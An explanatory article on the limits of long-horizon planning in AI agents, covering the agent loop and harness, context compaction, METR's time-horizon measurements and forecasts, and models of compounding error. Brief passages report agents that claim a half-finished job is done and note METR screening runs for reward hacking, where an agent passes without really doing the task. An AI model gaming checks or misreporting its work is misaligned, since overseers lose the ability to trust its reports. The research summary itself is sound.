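# The limits of long-horizon planning in current AI systems

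## What makes a task long, and how an AI agent works through it

Long-horizon planning means choosing and ordering actions toward a goal that lies many steps away, when early choices limit later ones. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning worked on this problem for decades before language models, often by having one part of a system set subgoals for another. Today the problem mostly concerns AI agents, which are language models running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or starting a program, receives the result, and chooses again.

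Agents now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. They also fail in ways that single-step tests would not reveal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, report a half-finished job as done, or drift away from the goal. People still commonly split large problems into parts for their agents and check each one.

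### One small job, step by step

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the loop in its developer documentation. A program sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, a tool request or both. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool request.

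Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows an agent through a small repair and gives illustrative sizes in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Users of a web application get an error after the program renews their login, and the developer asks for a fix. The record already holds about 7,850 tokens of instructions, project conventions and notes from earlier sessions, and the request adds 45. The agent opens the main login file (2,400 tokens), then a second file that it relies on (1,100). It reads two more files, one of them the existing tests, and searches the project for every use of the renewal function. Only after this reading can it explain that the program cancels the old login credential too early. It corrects the order, adds a test to catch the bug if it returns, runs the tests and reports that they all pass. By then the record holds almost 19,700 tokens,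 of which the agent's two edits make up 1,000.

Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. The agent opened the second file because the first one pointed to it, and it could not have made the edit without both. Even a job of a few minutes has dependent steps, which need the results of earlier ones.

Everything in this example apart from the model is the harness, which some authors call the scaffold. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, defines it as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. The harness also holds the stopping rules, which can end a run for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability. Anthropic gives the example of a repair that takes four passes through the loop: run the tests, read two files, edit and retest, report. With a cap of two passes, the harness would stop the run before the agent had edited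 anything.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in much the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out a consequence of the design. Codex makes each request to the model self-contained, so the harness sends the whole record again at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, then *n* steps send *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens leave a record of 100,000 tokens, but the harness has sent about five million to build it. Caching removes most of the repeated computation, and the cost of running the model then grows roughly in line with the record. (Counts of "turns" need care, incidentally. In Anthropic's developer documentation a turn is one pass through the loop. In Codex it is everything between the user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls.)

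The record cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists one million. A million tokens would hold about eighty repairs like the one above. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, all models recall details less accurately as the window fills, though accuracy declines more gradually in some models than in others.

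When the record nears the limit, the harness compacts it by having the model summarise the older part, then continues from the summary. In Anthropic's simulation, a conversation of roughly 14,400 tokens shrinks to about 1,700. The summary keeps the user's requests, the important pieces of code, the errors and their fixes, and the work still to do. The full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are lost, so the agent can refer to a file it read earlier but no longer has the exact text. Anthropic warns that a summary can drop a detail that turns out to matter later, and the agent may have no sign that anything is missing. A common precaution is to keep notes in a file outside the window and read them back when needed. Standing rules can also go in a file, and in Claude Code the harness supplies that file again with every request.

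By late 2026 the loop is no longer this simple. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a model that can keep working while a slow tool runs, take a correction from the user partway through, and hand parts of the job to subagents, which are other agents with their own context windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that in the company's tests the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand, and ran engineering work for days.

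### Four meanings of "long"

The length of a task can refer to at least four quantities, and people who quote figures about agents often mix them up.

The best-known measures of task length use human working time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some of the other tasks, it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. The people METR times are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, so someone who already knew it would probably be quicker.

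Run length is how long the agent itself works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. At the time, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. These figures don't conflict, because the time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, while run length depends on the agent's speed, what users asked for and how soon they interrupted.

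A task can also be long because it takes many steps. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between its start and completion. They distinguish this from the amount of text, which matters because of the context window, and from long-term memory, which concerns whether information survives from one step or session to a later one. An agent can work through many steps in a small context window if the harness keeps summarising.

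These measures can differ widely for the same task. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a software benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code. One of the programs, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, believes a human engineer working without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. At forty working hours a week, that makes the agent between 6 and 49 times faster, a range that shows how uncertain human-time estimates can be when nobody has timed a person. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, though the models may have seen the original program in training, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that this helped. Another MirrorCode run went on for 19 days without human intervention.

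*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the opposite case, an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for delivery. The run takes most of a month, but the agent acts only in short bursts, and a purchasing clerk would probably spend an hour or two working on the same order. The run is hard because the process may crash or the supplier may change the price during the wait. An agent rebuilding gotree faces different difficulties.

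### Dependent steps and the critical path

None of the four measures directly shows whether the parts of a task depend on one another. METR addresses this by defining a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people (or a thousand copies of a model) could finish them in an hour. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way. It contrasts these cases with debugging a complex system, where extra workers help little because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

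Most real projects lie between those extremes. Suppose a team wants a program that gathers a company's sales records from six old systems and uses them to produce forecasts. The work consists of ten subtasks that would each take a person four hours. Six of these are to write readers, one for each old system, and none of the readers depends on another. The other four must be done in order: merge the records into one database, write the calculations that run on it, build the forecasts on the calculations, and test and tune the whole program.

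Engineers draw such a project as a dependency graph, with a dot for each subtask and an arrow from each subtask to any that need its result. In this graph, arrows run from the six reading subtasks to the merging step, then through the last three subtasks one after another. The total work is 10 × 4 = 40 hours. The critical path, which is the longest chain of dependent steps, runs through any one of the reading subtasks and the four later subtasks, so it takes 5 × 4 = 20 hours.

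The critical path sets the minimum time the project can take, however many workers join it. One person needs 40 hours. Two need 28, because the reader subtasks take them three rounds of four hours and the remaining chain still takes 16. Three people need 24 hours and six need 20, but a seventh would have nothing to do. Faster workers shorten all these times in the same proportion. An agent that finished each subtask in half an hour would take five hours alone, or two and a half with six subagents sharing the reader subtasks.

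Those 40 hours could also have been structured differently. Ten independent subtasks would have a critical path of four hours, and under METR's rule they would count as a four-hour task done ten times. Ten subtasks in a single chain would have a critical path of 40 hours. A claim that an agent can do "a week of work" could mean any of these, and they place very different demands on the agent. In the chain, a mistake in the merging step can spoil the calculations, the forecasts and the tests, whereas a mistake in one of ten independent subtasks spoils only that subtask.

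### Making a plan, carrying it out and revising it

The graph above comes from someone who already understood the project. An agent that receives only the goal has to work out the subtasks and their order, do them, and notice when the order was wrong, and it can fail at any of these steps.

In the sales project, a bad plan might schedule the calculations before the design of the merged database is settled. A good plan can still be carried out badly, for example if one reader silently drops every refund. Failures to revise the plan are subtler. Suppose the merging step reveals that two of the old systems number their customers differently, so two finished readers need changes. If the agent patches over the mismatch and moves on, its forecasts will be wrong even though it planned sensibly and carried out each step as written. A test that checks only the final forecasts can't distinguish these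 three failures. Chen and colleagues observe more generally across the literature that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

Agents differ in how they divide their effort among the three. Codex, as Bolin describes it, has a built-in tool for updating a plan as the work proceeds. Other systems write a complete plan first, or plan one step at a time and look at the result before choosing the next. Chen and colleagues judge that committing to a plan early keeps the work coherent but makes it fragile when something unforeseen happens, while constant replanning uses more computation and can make the agent lose track of the overall task. They cite one direct comparison, on tasks that involve calling tools to handle data. Agents that made a full plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh at every step, and they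 used between a half and a third of the tokens. Those tasks were well defined, however. In debugging tasks like METR's, an agent can plan much less at the start, so it has to rely more on revision.

### Four explanations and five questions

Researchers and engineers disagree about why agents still fail on longer work. Some attribute the failures to the current generation of models and expect each new model to handle longer tasks. Others argue that small chances of error at each dependent step compound, so a long task can fail even when every step is fairly reliable. Many engineers focus on the harness, the software around the model, because the same model can get further with better tools, memory and error recovery. Others think agents lack judgment, which people supply when they choose the problem, divide it and decide whether the result is good.

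These explanations differ on five questions. Do benchmark results carry over to real work, where the goal is vaguer and often nobody has written the tests? Do agents stay on course over runs of days or weeks? When does it help to split work among parallel agents, given that adding agents can't shorten the critical path? Can a model divide a large problem and work out the dependencies by itself, or does it need a person's outline? And can an agent catch its own mistakes before later steps build on them?

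## The view that the limit moves with each new model

Many researchers and forecasters expect agents' current failures on long tasks to fade, because earlier failures did. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the same success rate on tasks that take 110 minutes, and by November 2026 the best models had reached that rate on tasks that take about a working week. On this view, a list of things agents can't do mostly describes the models that existed when it was written.

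The first two figures come from Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR introduced the time horizon. They found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from two seconds to 110 minutes takes nearly twelve doublings, and a trend that has lasted that long gives some reason to expect another doubling, despite current models' known weaknesses.

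Kwa and colleagues at METR also had a reason to think the remaining gap could close. Their *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but had more trouble putting many steps together. Such an agent mainly needs to become more reliable and recover better from its mistakes, and newer models have improved at both. The researchers classified 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 runs, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the counts can't show that models became more inclined to give up. They do fit the idea that each generation overcomes some obstacles and then meets others further on.

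Several forecasters build on this trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark while criticising the measure. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra thought the software predictions were much too conservative.

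### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score, and the 2025 paper used 170 of them. The shortest include a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

Kwa and colleagues next measured how long people take, drawing on more than 800 human attempts that totaled 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task with two successes of one hour and four hours counts as two hours long, where the ordinary average would give two and a half. Leaving out the failed attempts matters because only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the two sets that contain the longer tasks.

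METR then runs the agent six independent times on each task (the 2025 paper used about eight runs), with a limit on time and tokens for each run. It scores each run as a pass or a fail, and for tasks with a graded score it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without really doing the task. They use language models and keyword searches to help find suspicious runs, which several people review before METR settles the scores.

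Finally METR fits a curve to the passes and fails. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the agent's predicted chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses *h* and *β* separately for each agent, to make the observed results as likely as possible. Each task from a large family of similar ones gets less weight, so that twenty near-copies don't dominate. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives P = 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* controls how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

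Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 30% chance of success on a 48-hour task. These numbers are close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A model with a headline figure of 12 hours would fail at about one in five tasks that take a person a little over an hour.

The gap was smaller for the models in the 2025 paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The two horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. At 207 days per doubling, someone who needs 80% reliability would wait about sixteen months for the 80% horizon to grow fivefold and reach the current length of the 50% horizon.

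### From two hours to the end of the scale

Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228, and raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 days on the old one.

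Part of that faster trend comes from the change in tasks. When METR re-estimated some models on the new suite, its estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
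| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

All but one of these new estimates lie within the confidence intervals METR had already published, but together they tilt the line. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. For the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. (METR had no new-suite results for the earliest models, so it kept their old ones.)

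At the same time, METR replaced the software that runs its tests, which allows a small check on the rival view that the harness sets the limit. When METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems, their horizons differed by about 35% at most, some up and some down. That is noticeable but tiny compared with the growth since 2019. The comparison doesn't show how much a harness designed for much longer work could add.

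Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, brought the measurements close to the top of the scale. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code, a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The mistake had inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, and correcting it lowered recent figures by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the uncorrected one can't have been much above 15 hours. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

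Even the corrected figure depends heavily on a few tasks. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry repeated the calculation without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, while those of most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed and Opus 4.6 always passed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much luck on a few tasks can affect the result.

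In May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR would therefore have almost no way to tell if a model became much better at week-long work.

### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November it published results from them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with some that are more open-ended.

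Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main result, citing the news site The Information. Recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the best models keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. (They did less well on METR's new tests of judgment.)

A doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post that followed the January suite, had already estimated the same rate, up from about three times a year before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

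Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the new pace, they would reach it sooner. If the best models start from 40 hours in November 2026 and their horizon doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours in about seven and a half months, in the middle of 2027.

The weak point is the data on how long the tasks take people. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and experts or researchers had estimated the rest. Timing several professionals on a week-long task takes several weeks of work, and many of them may fail. As the scale extends to longer tasks, their stated lengths will probably rely more on estimates.

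### How far the numbers depend on the analysis

Many critics of the statistics accept that horizons have grown exponentially on these tasks. They question the figures for individual models and what a given increase means.

Barry fitted other curves to the same results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. One of his tests shows why. When he altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its actual results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there force a shallower slope. That slope raises the estimated 50% horizon because there are too few long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

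Human completion times add more noise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When these times are noisy, the lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated. Correcting for this could cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, though he is very unsure of the size of the effect. He thinks the choice of tasks matters most, often changing the estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

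Equal steps on METR's scale may not mean equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, to estimate the difficulty of each task from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Then they fitted a flexible curve from human time to difficulty. The curve is nearly straight for most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one.

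Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, on all 12 scores they compared.

The flat stretch mainly affects models of GPT-4's era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may well be a good record of growing ability even where its figures in minutes are misleading.

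Their warning about longer tasks matters more for anyone extending the trend. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours of human time. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a modest improvement could take a model from 40 hours to 160, whereas if it is steep, a large improvement could barely raise the figure. METR's November results fall in this range. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects more broadly, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same increase, as degrees on a thermometer do. If so, whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the choice of units.

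The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking failed human attempts into account, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

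The two results are compatible, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the time between doublings stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can alter the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have tended to take on the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If so, those professionals' times would make the harder tasks look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. If the times for the long, untimed tasks were overestimated, the true growth would be slower.

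### What a time horizon does not mean

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the 2025 paper, published a list of common misreadings on METR's website in January 2026. Besides the confusion with run length, it includes these points:

- The figure isn't precise. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.
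- It doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.
- It isn't a safe limit for delegation. Some jobs are worth handing over only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.
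- Twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the automation. An agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out.
- METR can't say anything about 99% reliability. To measure that, it would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

At its 50% horizon, a system tends to pass some tasks consistently and fail others consistently, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. In 83% of cases, a system either passed or failed a task on every attempt, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Rerunning an agent on a task it failed will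 therefore often produce the same failure.

Kwa is especially wary of claims about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people, while most projects that take people months depend on working with others. Kwa says the data can't settle whether a three-year horizon would mean that an agent could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. He still stands by the long-run growth rate, and considers it more important than the horizon of any one model.

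### Forecasts, and what followed

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a few hours in case the recent, faster trend was real.

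Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra didn't take that number literally and put more weight on the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

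METR's November figure, a working week or about 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. So the January forecast was too low and the March one looks too high, though models may have improved since. The March comparison is also a bit unfair to Cotra, who was thinking of tasks like those in the old suite, because METR has since added more open-ended ones.

Others had earlier expected too much progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. METR estimated that GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps.

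These errors look large in hours of task length but small in calendar time. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, Cotra's March guess was less than five months ahead of the November figure. If the errors stay that size, they would matter a lot to a company planning next quarter's work, but they would do little to weaken the claim that the limit keeps moving.

The trend might also speed up, because AI now does part of the research that produces new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic from early November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research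 right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Such forecasts depend heavily on how much easier each doubling is than the last. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress has a parameter for this, and Kwa notes that changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. He also says there is little data from which to estimate its value.

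A stronger objection is that the trend may not hold outside work that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models specifically for these subjects, where answers can be checked automatically, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR's suite has the same bias, as Kwa acknowledges. AI companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overstating what models can do in practice. The steep trend is good evidence that models will complete increasingly long software tasks that are well specified and checkable, but weaker evidence about other work.

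Cotra also gives an argument that the limit on software projects might disappear altogether. A month-long software project, unlike the debugging of one failing test, can be divided fairly well, and a team will usually finish it faster than one person. If large projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole project to carry it out might itself take two months.

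Eighty hours is one doubling away from METR's November figure, so at the present rate the 50% horizon would reach it around March 2027. But "consistently" implies a success rate higher than 50%. If the 80% horizon is still about ten times shorter, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would reach 80 hours roughly a year later.

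## The view that errors build up over dependent steps

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, whereas a person who can do a day's work can usually do another the next day. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and a single mistake can spoil the result.

### The arithmetic

If a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p* regardless of what came before, and any wrong step makes the task fail, then the agent succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes ten steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. An agent that looks nearly perfect in a test of single steps would therefore almost always fail a 500-step task.

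The formula applies to independent subtasks too, if the customer needs all of them. If each of ten subtasks has a 90% chance of success, all ten will succeed only 35% of the time. But someone can redo a failed independent subtask without redoing the others, whereas repairing a chain requires first finding the mistake.

Real agents don't follow the formula with a 1% error rate. A single request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls and still end in a working program, which would rarely happen if one call in a hundred were fatal. Either agents make errors much less often than that, or they repair many of them.

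### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found a way to test the idea without counting steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

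Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model has only one adjustable number, so the 50% horizon, or half-life (*h*), determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 2^(−t/h) = 0.8, which is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours could do 13-hour tasks with 80% reliability, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

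Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two adjustable numbers. He called for a proper statistical test. If the model was right, it suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that the agents of early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People in METR's data did better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would predict 2^(−8), or 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which looks like a mistake, so the gap is wider than Ord thought. People may be better at correcting earlier errors. But the figures also combine people of different ability, and the strongest would account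 for most of the successes on long tasks.

### Measured ratios for recent models

In METR's first paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise.

Most later models are further from the prediction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted success curves to METR's public results on the enlarged task suite. Applying METR's formula for the 80% horizon to Zhao's slopes gives these ratios:

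| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life model | any | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 38 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 h 36 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.10 |

A half-life of 11 hours implies an 80% horizon of over three and a half hours for Opus 4.6, but the fitted curve gives 68 minutes.

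The ratios for individual models are uncertain. METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, as reported on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Zhao's refit of the older suite gives GPT-5 a ratio of 0.29. Barry's March note for METR compared curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the best curve gave every model the same slope and therefore the same ratio. The order of the models in the table may be mostly noise.

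The fact that all seven ratios are below 0.32 is harder to dismiss, but some of that gap may also come from the method. Noisy human times and a few failures on very short tasks can inflate the 50% horizon, and they also tend to lower the 80% horizon. When Barry excluded the short-task failures, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, compared with a 50% horizon of nine hours, so the ratio was above 0.22. That is still below Ord's prediction but much closer to it.

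### Why the half-life model misses

One explanation leaves the constant failure rate intact. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, and averaging over them produces a curve that no single task follows. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its success rate over the whole set is

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/100)

This reaches 80% at 44 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Every task follows the half-life model exactly, yet the agent's overall results look like those in the table. Ord anticipated this in a footnote.

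METR reported all-or-nothing results for GPT-5 on many tasks of similar length, which suggests that difficulty does vary widely. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which also helps to flatten the fitted curves.

A rival explanation is that the failure rate falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts last:

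S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The number *s* sets the time scale, and *κ* determines how risk changes with time. When *κ* is 1, the risk is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The risk falls over time when *κ* is below 1, as it does for infants who survive their first weeks, and rises when *κ* is above 1, as it does for worn machinery. Hamilton's estimates of *κ* were below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. If *κ* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

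This persuaded Ord to drop the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, Ord concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model suggests, and worse on short ones. A falling risk would make sense if most failures came from misunderstanding the task at the start, or if agents that got through the early steps had set themselves up to recover later.

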